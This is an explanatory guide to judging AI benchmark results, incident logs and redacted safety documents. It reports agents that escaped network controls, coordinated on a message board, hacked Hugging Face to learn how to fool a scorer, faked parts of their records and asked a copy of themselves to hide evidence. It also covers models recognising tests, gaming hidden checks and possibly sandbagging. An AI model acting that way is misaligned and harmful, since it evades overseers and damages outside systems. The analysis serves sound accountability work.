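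OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of the 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them. Most commonly, the tests required details that the problem description never mentioned. One problem could be solved only with a function called get_annotation, because the hidden tests checked for that name. Other tests checked for extra features. One description covered a single bug, but the tests also covered two others that the original programmers had fixed at the same time.

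The 59.4 per cent figure applies only to the audited problems, which OpenAI chose because a model often failed them. The audit did not examine the rest of the 500. The figure represents about 82 problems, or 16.4 per cent of the full set. If those 82 are impossible, no model could legitimately score above 83.6 per cent. The best score at the time was 80.9 per cent, so most of the remaining room for improvement would have been in problems that no model could properly solve.

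Some models had apparently solved coding tasks by remembering the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. OpenAI then used another model to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about the problems for up to 15 turns each. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem for at least some tasks. The questioning model had the answers and might have leaked them, so OpenAI used a further model to check the strongest cases for leaks. Training on public code is a likely explanation, because the problems and their solutions had been on the internet for years.

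OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew the recommendation five months later. The second audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, covered the 731 public tasks in the newer test. An automated filter flagged 286 for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken, and software engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken overall.

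The highest pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. The higher score means passing 587 tasks, but the engineers counted only 482 sound ones, so by their count the model passed at least 105 broken tasks. Some of these had tests so loose that an incomplete fix could pass. In others, the model may have guessed or remembered what the tests required. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' own histories.

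A faulty test can raise or lower a score, and a reader who sees only the score cannot tell which. The usual advice is to treat differences of a few points on such a test as meaningless and to check whether anyone has published an audit of it. OpenAI could do these audits because it had every task, every hidden test and thousands of attempts to study. Outsiders have the same tasks if the test is public, and engineers elsewhere had complained about SWE-Bench Pro before OpenAI did.

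### What outsiders cannot repeat

Tests for dangerous abilities are usually secret, in part because the questions could help somebody build a weapon. Secrecy also prevents the leak of answers into training data that affected SWE-bench Verified. But it stops outsiders from checking for that benchmark's other problem, hidden tests that reject correct answers. Rejecting correct answers understates a model's abilities, which in a test of hacking or biological weapons makes a dangerous model look safe.

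A developer can choose which runs of a test to publish, just as it can choose which tests to publish. Suppose a model's true success rate on a hacking task is 30 per cent, and a developer runs five batches of ten attempts while it adjusts the test. There is about a 55 per cent chance that at least one batch will have no more than one success. If the developer published only that batch, somebody who repeated the test could discover this. If the test is secret, readers depend on the developer to state how many batches it ran.

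Another gap concerns how much effort testers put into elicitation, the work of getting a model to perform at its best. A better harness, a larger budget or more careful prompts can raise a model's score a great deal. For example, AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens in its collection of shorter hacking tasks so that it can compare new models with old ones, and it says this understates what they can do. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt under that limit, and all six on every attempt without it.

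AISI set a budget of 100 million tokens on the simulated networks, and scores were still rising when the models reached it. AISI expected a larger budget to raise them further, so its result of three in ten is closer to a minimum for that network than a best estimate. When a developer reports that a model stayed below a danger threshold, readers should look for the token budget and evidence that the score had levelled off. If the card gives neither, the model may have stayed below the threshold only because the testers stopped early.

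Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and this is the hardest problem to check for. In an example from OpenAI's first audit, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning on one problem that "Hidden tests will check new behavior", although the task had not mentioned hidden tests. The model used this insight to pass. A model that recognised a safety test might behave better than it would with a real user, or deliberately fail if the test measured dangerous skills.

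METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned a good deal about its test environment. This doesn't show that the model changed its behaviour as a result, and the amount of cheating METR found suggests that it wasn't trying very hard to look good. But such reasoning weakens any conclusion that a model is safe because it behaved well in a test. Repeating the test doesn't help, because the model can recognise it again and give the same misleading result.

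METR was somewhat reassured by the misbehaviour it saw because OpenAI had detected and reported it. The incidents OpenAI shared included attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. If a later model showed much less misbehaviour, METR might become more worried, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. A low rate of deception in a model card could therefore mean either that the model had become more honest or that it had become better at hiding deception. METR thinks that tests before release cannot distinguish these cases without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

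## Checking whether an incident log is complete

An incident log lists events in which a model caused harm, came close to it or acted without authorisation. A reader can check an entry much as they would check a claim in a model card. Missing entries are harder to detect, because the log contains no sign of an event that was never recorded.

### Five steps from event to entry

Before an event appears in a public log, someone has to detect it, identify the model responsible, decide that it meets the log's definition, report it, and publish the report. Events can be lost at any of these five steps. If each step lost 20 per cent of the events that reached it (an invented figure), only about a third would appear in the log (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

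Logs also differ in what they count. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus on what an AI "incident" was as of July 2025. Its own definition includes near misses, meaning events that could have caused harm but did not. California's law is much narrower. The text of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

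- Somebody accesses, changes or steals a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

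Deception is the only kind of incident that can count before anyone is harmed, but it does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit it.

New York's final law aligns some key definitions with California's, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's summary. The EU's AI Act uses a different term, "serious incident", which covers a wider range of harm.

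| | California | New York (from January 2027) | EU, for models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer must report | Critical safety incidents | Critical safety incidents | Serious incidents, including death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after a determination or a reasonable belief | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
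| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

New York's reporting period can also start earlier than California's. Under the text published by the New York State Senate, the 72 hours may begin when the developer learns facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) lists this standard among the main differences between the two laws. The standard should make it harder for a company to postpone its deadline by leaving an investigation unfinished.

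Both states require the developer to give a warning within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The warning can go to the police or another suitable authority, so the office that keeps the log may not be the first to hear about the most urgent cases.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. The test measured how well models could hack, and OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards. The agents got around controls meant to keep them off the internet and away from each other.

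The first signs had come two months earlier. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that an agent first messaged others on 12 May, during a training run. In late May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. Heavy agent activity caused an outage on 4 July, and the security team opened an incident the next day. OpenAI says the leaders handling that incident did not know about the agents' message board or understand how significant the agents' communication was. The company made some repairs and resumed its hacking tests.

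By 8 July the agents had a new message board. They broke into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, and Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, 68 days after the first message. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on others. Detection by one team was evidently not enough, because the people who could have connected the events did not have all the information.

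Hugging Face found the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own agents until 20 July. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI discovered the connection when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them. For four days, the attack was public but would not have appeared on any list of OpenAI's incidents.

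OpenAI announced its role on 21 July and added to the account over the next five weeks. OpenAI (2026) first described one of the models as "pre-release". A week later it said the model was an internal research prototype it had never intended to release. It also disclosed in that update that agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more accounts during other evaluations.

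A log entry from the first week would have omitted those accounts. If the attack had been reportable in California and the 15 days had started on 20 July, OpenAI's report would have been due on 4 August, three weeks before the company published its full technical findings. SB 53 lets a developer amend a report when it learns more but does not require it to, so an entry filed on time may never be corrected or completed.

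### What the outside investigators examined

OpenAI brought in the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. Three researchers spent a total of six days at the company between 29 July and 16 August. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is 91 pages long.

The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The unreleased research model accounted for roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved and GPT-5.6 Sol for the rest. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to complete in the intended way, and were looking for a way to cheat. OpenAI had said in July that the agents broke into Hugging Face for the test's answers, but the investigators concluded that they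 were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

The investigators also checked whether their own evidence was complete. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a search can miss agents that behaved in unexpected ways. When the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI supplied a second, overlapping set of 1,196 transcripts, chosen by searching for use of the message board. The investigators then took 100 random messages from the board and tried to find the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. Because many transcripts had small gaps, they estimated that they could see a bit over 90 per cent of that activity.

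A reader can do the same with an incident log by taking events from another source and counting how many appear in the log. The result applies only to the kind of event in that source. For example, messages from one board are weak evidence about agents that communicated somewhere else. Wijk and his co-authors found messages outside the board, but thought they were a small minority.

Wijk and colleagues could not read all of the more than a thousand very long transcripts themselves, so they delegated most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They caught several errors by these agents, expected there were others, and could not rule out deliberate deception.

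The investigation had to answer seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed. OpenAI set the period from 26 June to 13 July, though nearly all the evidence dated from 7 July or later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives 7 July as the start.

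The investigators agreed not to examine several other matters:

- whether OpenAI's safeguards worked
- how far the security breach extended
- how well OpenAI had investigated the incident and planned its repairs
- whether the agents' behaviour was part of a broader pattern of similar incidents

The report's scope also excluded the agents' use of message boards since May and their intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The report is therefore good evidence about one incident, but it is little help in judging how many others a complete log would contain.

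METR has proposed a much broader investigation that would also trace the behaviour to its causes in training. It acknowledges that this could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Six days of access could hardly have been enough for that, even without the agreed limits.

### Below California's threshold

The public learned all this because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to disclose it. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

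No death or injury from the attack has come to light, which rules out those of the four categories that require one. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, as this one was, but nothing published suggests that it caused anywhere near $1 billion in damage.

Deception is the closest fit. The investigators found that agents had faked small parts of their own records in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, mostly as experiments in fooling the scorer. Greenblatt wrote in a summary of the investigation that agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". This evidence supports the emergency office's conclusion, although the office announced its conclusion 16 days before the investigators published it.

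The law's exclusion for evaluations covers only deception, and only in an evaluation designed to elicit it. Mission Local makes the exclusion sound broader by describing the law as covering only incidents outside an evaluation. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, so a lawyer could argue that the exclusion did not apply to the faked records. The lawyer would still have to show that the records were aimed at OpenAI's controls or monitoring and demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk.

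A spokesperson for the emergency office defended the narrow threshold, telling Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". The threshold may also help the office, which must review every incident report that developers file. If companies had to report every stolen password, staff might overlook a more important report.

But the legislature said it wanted incident reports to keep authorities informed of "ongoing and emerging risks", and a threshold that mostly requires death, injury or disaster seems poorly suited to that. The attack on Hugging Face revealed a new danger although nobody is known to have been hurt, and warnings are most useful before anyone is.

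California's SB 53 requires a yearly review of its definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but not of "critical safety incident". The legislature would have to revise that definition on its own initiative, although Governor Gavin Newsom's office says lawmakers designed the law to be updated. New York may be able to adjust its rules more easily because its new office can make regulations.

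OpenAI notified EU authorities of the attack, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI. An incident can therefore be missing from California's reports even though EU authorities were told about it. The notice doesn't establish that EU law required it, because a company may report as a precaution.

### The 80 losses of control in California's lawsuit

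California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. According to the complaint, OpenAI told his office it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", CBS News reported in *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that the company reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

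The state alleges under general California law that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading people about the safety of its testing, and that its conduct is a public nuisance. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order changes to the company's practices and make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. He is also seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation.

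No court had ruled on these allegations when IBTimes UK reported the case. Drew Pusateri, a spokesperson for OpenAI, objected that the state seemed to be singling the company out for a problem that all the major AI labs have recognised. He said the company had worked extensively and transparently to address the problem, including by publishing detailed reports and strengthening its safeguards.

The figure of 80 suggests how much longer a company's own list can be than the public one. But we can't tell from it how serious the cases were or how OpenAI counted them. The Hugging Face attack could count as one loss of control or 700, depending on whether OpenAI counted incidents or agents. A rival that reported five cases might have safer models, a stricter definition or weaker monitoring.

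The more thoroughly a developer searches its records, the more incidents it will find, and the total may later appear in a lawsuit against it. If it never searches, it has nothing to hand over. This gives companies a reason to search less carefully, though it doesn't mean California was wrong to sue.

Some incidents also take months to become public. Mission Local reported in September that Reuters had linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which nobody had previously disclosed. Any log is therefore likely to undercount incidents from recent months. Readers can check for this by returning to the log later and comparing the totals for the same period.

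### What GovAI would change

Zaheed Kara, who wrote the GovAI brief, published it in September, before the lawsuit. He notes that the public had learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, AI companies, companies that agents had breached, and government evaluators. Several jurisdictions already had reporting laws, so he took this as a sign of important gaps in them. The brief makes seven recommendations:

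1. Require developers to report near misses.
2. Cover incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways of tracing an agent to its source.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Try out safe harbours, which protect companies from some penalties, to encourage candid and early reports.
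7. Make developers plan how to fix failures, check that they do so, and share the lessons across the industry.

Reporting near misses would probably fill more of the gaps in California's log than any other change. The law already covers internal use, so extending it to more settings would change little if developers still had to report only deaths or disasters. Better tracing would help with cases like the four days in July when nobody had connected a public attack to OpenAI. A safe harbour would reduce the penalties developers risk by looking carefully for incidents.

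These changes would also make the totals harder to compare. A developer with good monitoring would report more near misses than one with poor monitoring, even if their models were equally dangerous, so readers couldn't assume that the developer with the longest list had the worst record.

The recommendations also concentrate on developers, but those who release model weights have trouble observing what happens when other people run their models, as Matias and Zhang (2026) point out in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*. They want incident reporting to extend to everyone in the supply chain. Until it does, an empty log from the developer of a downloadable model will be weaker evidence that no incidents occurred than an empty log from a company that runs its model on its own servers.

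### Estimating what two lists missed

Comparing two separate lists of incidents can give a rough estimate of how many are missing from both. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then count how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

Suppose a developer publishes a list of 20 incidents and a group of journalists compiles a list of 15 for the same period. Six incidents appear on both. (These numbers are invented.) The journalists found six of the developer's 20, or 30 per cent. If they found 30 per cent of all incidents, and that came to 15, there must have been 50 in total:

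N = (n₁ × n₂) / m = (20 × 15) / 6 = 50

Here n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the two lists, and m is the number of incidents they share. Together the lists contain 20 + 15 − 6 = 29 different incidents, so an estimated 21 others appear on neither list.

This estimate is very imprecise because there are only six shared incidents. A 95 per cent interval, calculated with the same exact method as the intervals for test attempts, runs from 33 to 113 incidents. The calculation supports the conclusion that some incidents are missing, but little more.

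It also assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that an incident on one list is no more likely than any other incident to appear on the second. This is often false for AI incidents because one disclosure prompts another. After OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face attack, other companies found and disclosed similar incidents, and journalists started looking for more.

If the journalists in the example copied six more incidents from the developer's list, their list would grow to 21 and the two lists would share 12. The estimate would fall to (20 × 21) / 12 = 35, even though the real number of incidents had not changed and the two lists together still contained the same 29. Copying therefore makes the lists look more complete than they are. The most dramatic incidents have a similar effect because they tend to appear on every list, while minor ones tend to be missing from all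 of them.

Other problems push the estimate up. If the developer lists mostly internal incidents and the journalists mostly external ones, the overlap will be small even if both lists are nearly complete. The estimate also rises if the reader fails to recognise the same event under two descriptions. Missing two of the six matches raises it to 75. Before calculating, the reader should confirm that both lists cover the same period and define an incident in roughly the same way, and compare dates, models and victims to find the matches.

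No version of the method can count incidents that had no chance of reaching either list. If agents conceal an intrusion so well that neither the developer nor the victim notices it, the estimate leaves it out.

### When the log has no entries

An empty log can mean that no incidents happened, that nobody detected them, or that nobody had a duty to report them. If we again assume that a third of incidents reach the log, a company that had four incidents would have an empty log about 20 per cent of the time.

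The developer's other documents can help a reader choose between these explanations. A framework or model card may describe how the company monitors its agents during internal tests and who reviews the alerts. If the company doesn't monitor its agents, an empty log is weak evidence that they behaved well. Even if the documents describe good monitoring, an empty log is only modest evidence, because one of OpenAI's teams saw the warning signs in May and the company still missed the attack in July.

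The next step is to check which events the log's keeper asks for. In a September explainer, CNA found no broad US duty to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. Some events must be disclosed elsewhere. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, and every state requires notice of certain leaks of personal data. If an incident appears in one of these records but not in the log, the log does not cover every incident, though the developer may have broken no rule.

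California's first yearly incident summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the California Office of Emergency Services' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The office considers the Hugging Face attack, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company, below the threshold for a report. The summary could therefore truthfully give a total of zero for the year of the attack.

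A total above zero would at least show that developers or members of the public had sent reports that the office took up. If the office breaks the total down by type or by internal use, readers could see which kinds of incident are reported. Over several years, the summaries might show a trend, but a rise could come from better detection, a new definition or more companies above the legal threshold.

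Because the summary will be anonymous and aggregated, readers can't use it for the two-list method, which depends on finding the same incident on both lists. The Attorney General will publish a separate yearly summary of reports from AI companies' employees, also without names. Officials with access to both sets of original reports could compare them, estimate how many incidents are missing, and publish the estimate without identifying anybody.

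## What developers and states keep from the public

Developers and state offices withhold some facts from the public, usually with the law's permission. Incident logs can also be incomplete because nobody noticed an event. A reader can't recover the withheld facts, but can often find out what kind of fact is missing, who withheld it, and whether anybody outside the company has seen it.

### Reasons for withholding

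Developers withhold material for five main reasons. The last column of the table gives the nearest ground to each for redaction in *California § 22757.12* (2025), the section of SB 53 that governs published documents.

| Reason | Example from a frontier model | Ground in SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | How the developer filters its training data | Trade secrets |
| Security of model weights | Where the weights are stored and which staff can copy them | The developer's cybersecurity |
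| Dangerous technical detail | The steps a model suggested in a test of biological-weapons skills | Public safety or national security |
| Personal data | Customers' conversations that staff read while investigating misuse | Compliance with another law, such as a privacy law |
| Pending investigation | Logs of an agent's break-in that the police are still studying | None, unless a court order or another law requires secrecy |

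On this wording, OpenAI could not cite California's lawsuit by itself as a reason to redact a transparency report.

Some reasons for cutting a passage are temporary. An investigation ends, and a training method loses its value once rivals have worked it out, but instructions for growing a pathogen stay dangerous. Section 22757.12 does not require a developer to restore a passage when the reason for cutting it no longer applies, so a reader may have to ask for it.

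### Redactions in California and New York

SB 53 lets a frontier developer redact a document the law requires it to publish if the redaction is "necessary" to protect one of the interests the law lists. The developer must describe the "character and justification" of the redaction in the published version and keep the redacted text for five years. But the description only has to be as detailed as the reason for secrecy allows, so "removed to protect a trade secret" might be enough. This section of the law doesn't require any office to approve the redaction, or the developer to send anyone the full text.

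New York's rule, in section 1421 of the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, is almost identical. An earlier version of the RAISE Act would have given officials more information. According to law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), large developers would have had to make unredacted safety protocols available to the state's homeland security division and Attorney General, pay for a yearly independent audit, and publish a summary of the audit.

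Governor Kathy Hochul signed the replacement text of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Under Section 1421, the developer must now keep the full version but need not show it to officials. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* lists outside audits among the provisions that lawmakers dropped.

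A model card with no redactions may leave out more than one with several. Both states ask large developers for "summaries" of their risk assessments, and any summary omits most of the original. Suppose an assessment includes a paragraph about a safeguard that failed. If the developer copies the assessment into its model card and redacts that paragraph, it has to give a reason. If it writes a new summary that never mentions the safeguard, it has redacted nothing and doesn't have to explain the omission, unless the omission makes the summary misleading about catastrophic risk.

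### Records in government files

California exempts entire incident reports and internal-use summaries from public-records requests, so the Office of Emergency Services can withhold an incident report that contains no trade secrets or dangerous details. New York exempts the same documents, and its exemption still applies when the state passes a report to another government body, according to the codified text from the New York State Senate.

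New York's exemption refers to reports on internal use "pursuant to" section 1421, but the duty to send those summaries is in section 1422. A journalist might therefore argue that the summaries are open to the public. A court would probably read the exemption as the legislature intended, and the state's ordinary exemption for trade secrets could still protect parts of a summary.

Under both laws, the yearly incident reports that the two state offices will publish must also leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. A developer that redacts a model card must describe the kind of information it removed, but neither law requires a state office to do the same for its yearly report.

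Federal agencies may also hold information about a model, for instance from a voluntary test before release. Anyone can request federal records under the Freedom of Information Act, but its fourth exemption protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information. For decades, courts commonly decided whether information was confidential by asking whether its release would cause the company substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a case about a newspaper's request to the Department of Agriculture for the amount each store received in food stamps.

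The Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has promised to keep it private too. It did not decide whether the promise is required. Three justices would also have required genuine harm to the owner's business. AI developers should easily meet the majority's standard, since they normally keep unpublished test results private and can ask for a promise before handing them over. A 2016 amendment requires agencies to foresee some harm before they withhold a record, but judges have disagreed about how much that adds in cases about business information.

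### Confidentiality in the European Union

*Article 78* of the European Union's AI Act requires the European Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets and source code they obtain in their work, as well as inspections, investigations and audits. *Recital 167*, an explanatory passage in the same law, adds the integrity of criminal and administrative proceedings. European law therefore expressly mentions pending investigations, but this rule covers what officials may reveal, not what developers may redact.

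The Act's rules for the largest general-purpose AI (GPAI) models come with a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025). A company that signs it writes a full report on each model for the Commission's AI Office. The company has to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and it may leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its safeguards if published. It need not publish a summary for a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the code's rules for comparing models.

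Measure 10.2, the code's public transparency provision, does not require companies to mark what they removed or explain why. A European summary may therefore give readers less idea of what is missing than a Californian model card would. The AI Office can ask for much more, including detailed descriptions of the model's architecture and of every evaluation under the code's safety chapter. Companies must keep this material for at least ten years.

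Businesses that build products on a model, such as a European firm that sells hospital software, may have access to documentation that the public lacks. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* on artificialintelligenceact.eu explains that a company that signs the code's transparency chapter should give these businesses the necessary documentation within 14 days, unless it has a legitimate reason for delay. The code only recommends making the documentation public.

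### Models that never leave the company

A developer that keeps a model for its own staff can avoid nearly all public disclosure about it, because only deployment triggers a transparency report. New York's definition of deployment excludes giving a model to an outsider mainly for development or evaluation, so even months of testing by an outside firm would not count as deployment. A large developer's public framework must cover risk from internal use, but it does not have to name any model.

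The state learns a little more than the public does, because large developers send it confidential summaries of internal-use risk. In California, these are due every three months unless the developer chooses another reasonable schedule. In New York, the office must agree to any other schedule, and Davis Wright Tremaine suggests that companies consider negotiating one with fewer summaries.

A developer below the revenue threshold does not have to send these summaries. If it never releases its model and no critical safety incident occurs, these disclosure rules do not require it to tell anyone that the model exists. This may be rare, because training a frontier model is expensive, but a well-funded new company could be in this position.

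Even a large developer's internal model can stay unknown to the public. People outside OpenAI learned about the research prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack because it broke into servers outside the company.

### How lawmakers narrowed SB 53

California's internal-use summaries are confidential because of late changes to SB 53. An earlier version of the bill included risk assessments of internal models in its public disclosure requirements, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025. The amended bill replaced that requirement with confidential summaries for the Office of Emergency Services.

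Lawmakers made this and other changes to "address opposition concerns", according to the committee. Several of the others also reduced what outsiders could learn or do:

- They dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030.
- They limited certain kinds of critical safety incident to events that actually cause harm.
- They allowed false statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith.
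- They removed contractors from the protections for whistleblowers.
- They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

The committee did not say which group had asked for which change. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, while the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups opposed it unless lawmakers amended it further. Anthropic and a large coalition of civil society, labour and AI safety groups supported it. The committee warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions, because the latest amendments were less than a week old.

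The final law dropped the audits, so it relies on developers to judge their own redactions and on the Attorney General to suspect unfair ones. An auditor who read the full documents could have told the public whether the redactions were fair.

### The case for secrecy and the case against it

Developers can point out that publication is irreversible. A trade secret loses its legal protection once the owner publishes it, and a rival can then use it for free. Maienza observes in *Trade Secrets in the AI Era*, an article for the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, that an AI system's competitive edge often lies in how the company trained it, not in its source code. Two sentences about data filtering might save a competitor months of failed experiments. If that competitor is a less careful company or a hostile government, secrecy protects the public as well as the developer's profits.

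Confidentiality may also make risk assessments more honest. An engineer who expects only colleagues and a few officials to read an assessment can write plainly that a safeguard failed. If the company were going to publish the assessment on its website, lawyers and publicists would probably edit it first, and officials might learn less from it than from a confidential one.

Some of the secrets also belong to other companies. Andrea Martinez, writing for the American University Business Law Review, notes that developers often license outsiders' proprietary information to build and test their models, under agreements not to disclose it. She adds that SB 53 allows redactions only in published documents, so a developer has no right to redact the summaries it sends to the state and has to trust the state to protect them.

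Critics point out that the company decides what counts as secret and benefits from defining it broadly. A catastrophe would harm people outside the company, but they can't judge whether a redaction is justified because they can't read the redacted text. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) similarly argues that under Article 78 of the EU's AI Act, officials face a high bar because disclosure must be "strictly necessary", while a company can often obstruct access just by claiming confidentiality.

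The argument about honesty also depends on a competent official reading the confidential document. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to collect the internal-use summaries and protect them from unauthorised access. The office must review incident reports, but the law does not require it to review the summaries. An honest warning in a summary could therefore go unread while the public assumes that somebody is dealing with it.

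Developers have a strong case for keeping their methods secret and a much weaker one for keeping their findings secret. A rival learns very little about how to build a model from hearing that the model crossed a danger threshold, that a safeguard failed, or that the company ran a test ten times. Readers therefore generally have more reason to be suspicious when a developer withholds results than when it withholds methods. Some information is borderline, such as the amount of computing power behind a new model, which helps rivals but also helps readers judge how far the model's abilities may have advanced.

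### How to read a redaction

A reader who finds a gap in a document can work through four steps:

1. Work out what kind of fact is missing, using the developer's stated reason and the sentences around the gap.
2. Find the conclusion that the missing passage supports, and ignore the passage. Does the remaining evidence still support the conclusion?
3. Find out whether anyone outside the company has read the full text.
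4. Look for that person's published opinion of the redactions, and check what the developer asked them to judge.

The last two steps are rarely possible, but METR has published its opinion of the redactions in several of Anthropic's documents. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examines Anthropic's assessment of whether Claude Opus 4.6 might act on its own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, for example by hiding flaws in code or interfering with safety research. METR received the full report, including five passages left out of the public version.

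A footnote gave the reason for each redaction. Anthropic attributed four to "intellectual property protection" and one to "public safety reasons". METR found these labels mostly fair. However, one of the four passages labeled as intellectual property contained none, though it was commercially sensitive, and METR thought the public-safety label should also have mentioned operational security. The difference between intellectual property and commercial sensitivity could have mattered if Anthropic had redacted the passage under SB 53, which lists trade secrets but not commercial sensitivity as grounds for redaction. But the usual legal definition of a trade secret is broad, so the passage might have qualified anyway.

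The missing passages did not greatly affect METR's conclusions. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was "very low but not negligible". It also thought that publishing the five passages would have some downside for Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk, although Anthropic could have released some information from one of them with little downside. Readers who trust METR can therefore treat these redactions as minor.

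Anthropic also privately answered more than two dozen questions from METR, and METR's public review included some of what it learned, which had not been in the report. Anthropic had scanned the tasks it used to train the model, looking for any that might reward seeking power. The scan failed to run on 4 per cent of them, and staff gave those a basic check by hand.

Anthropic also admitted problems with its experiments on SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can secretly carry out a suspicious side task while doing ordinary work. Opus 4.6 had probably done worse on the test than Anthropic reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's ability to deceive, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments.

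Neither fact was hidden by a redaction, and METR says it did not review whether Anthropic should have included each thing it shared privately. A reader who checked only the five redactions would have correctly concluded that they hid little of importance, but would have missed both facts. Private answers also led METR to soften or withdraw some of its criticisms. Where METR does not repeat an answer, readers can't tell whether the change it prompted was justified.

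In an earlier case, a conclusion did depend on the missing text. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers a similar assessment of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic had cut technical details of how it filtered data, trained its models and changed them between generations, as well as the status of some internal research. METR judged the cuts reasonable on balance and confirmed that Anthropic had marked each one where it occurred.

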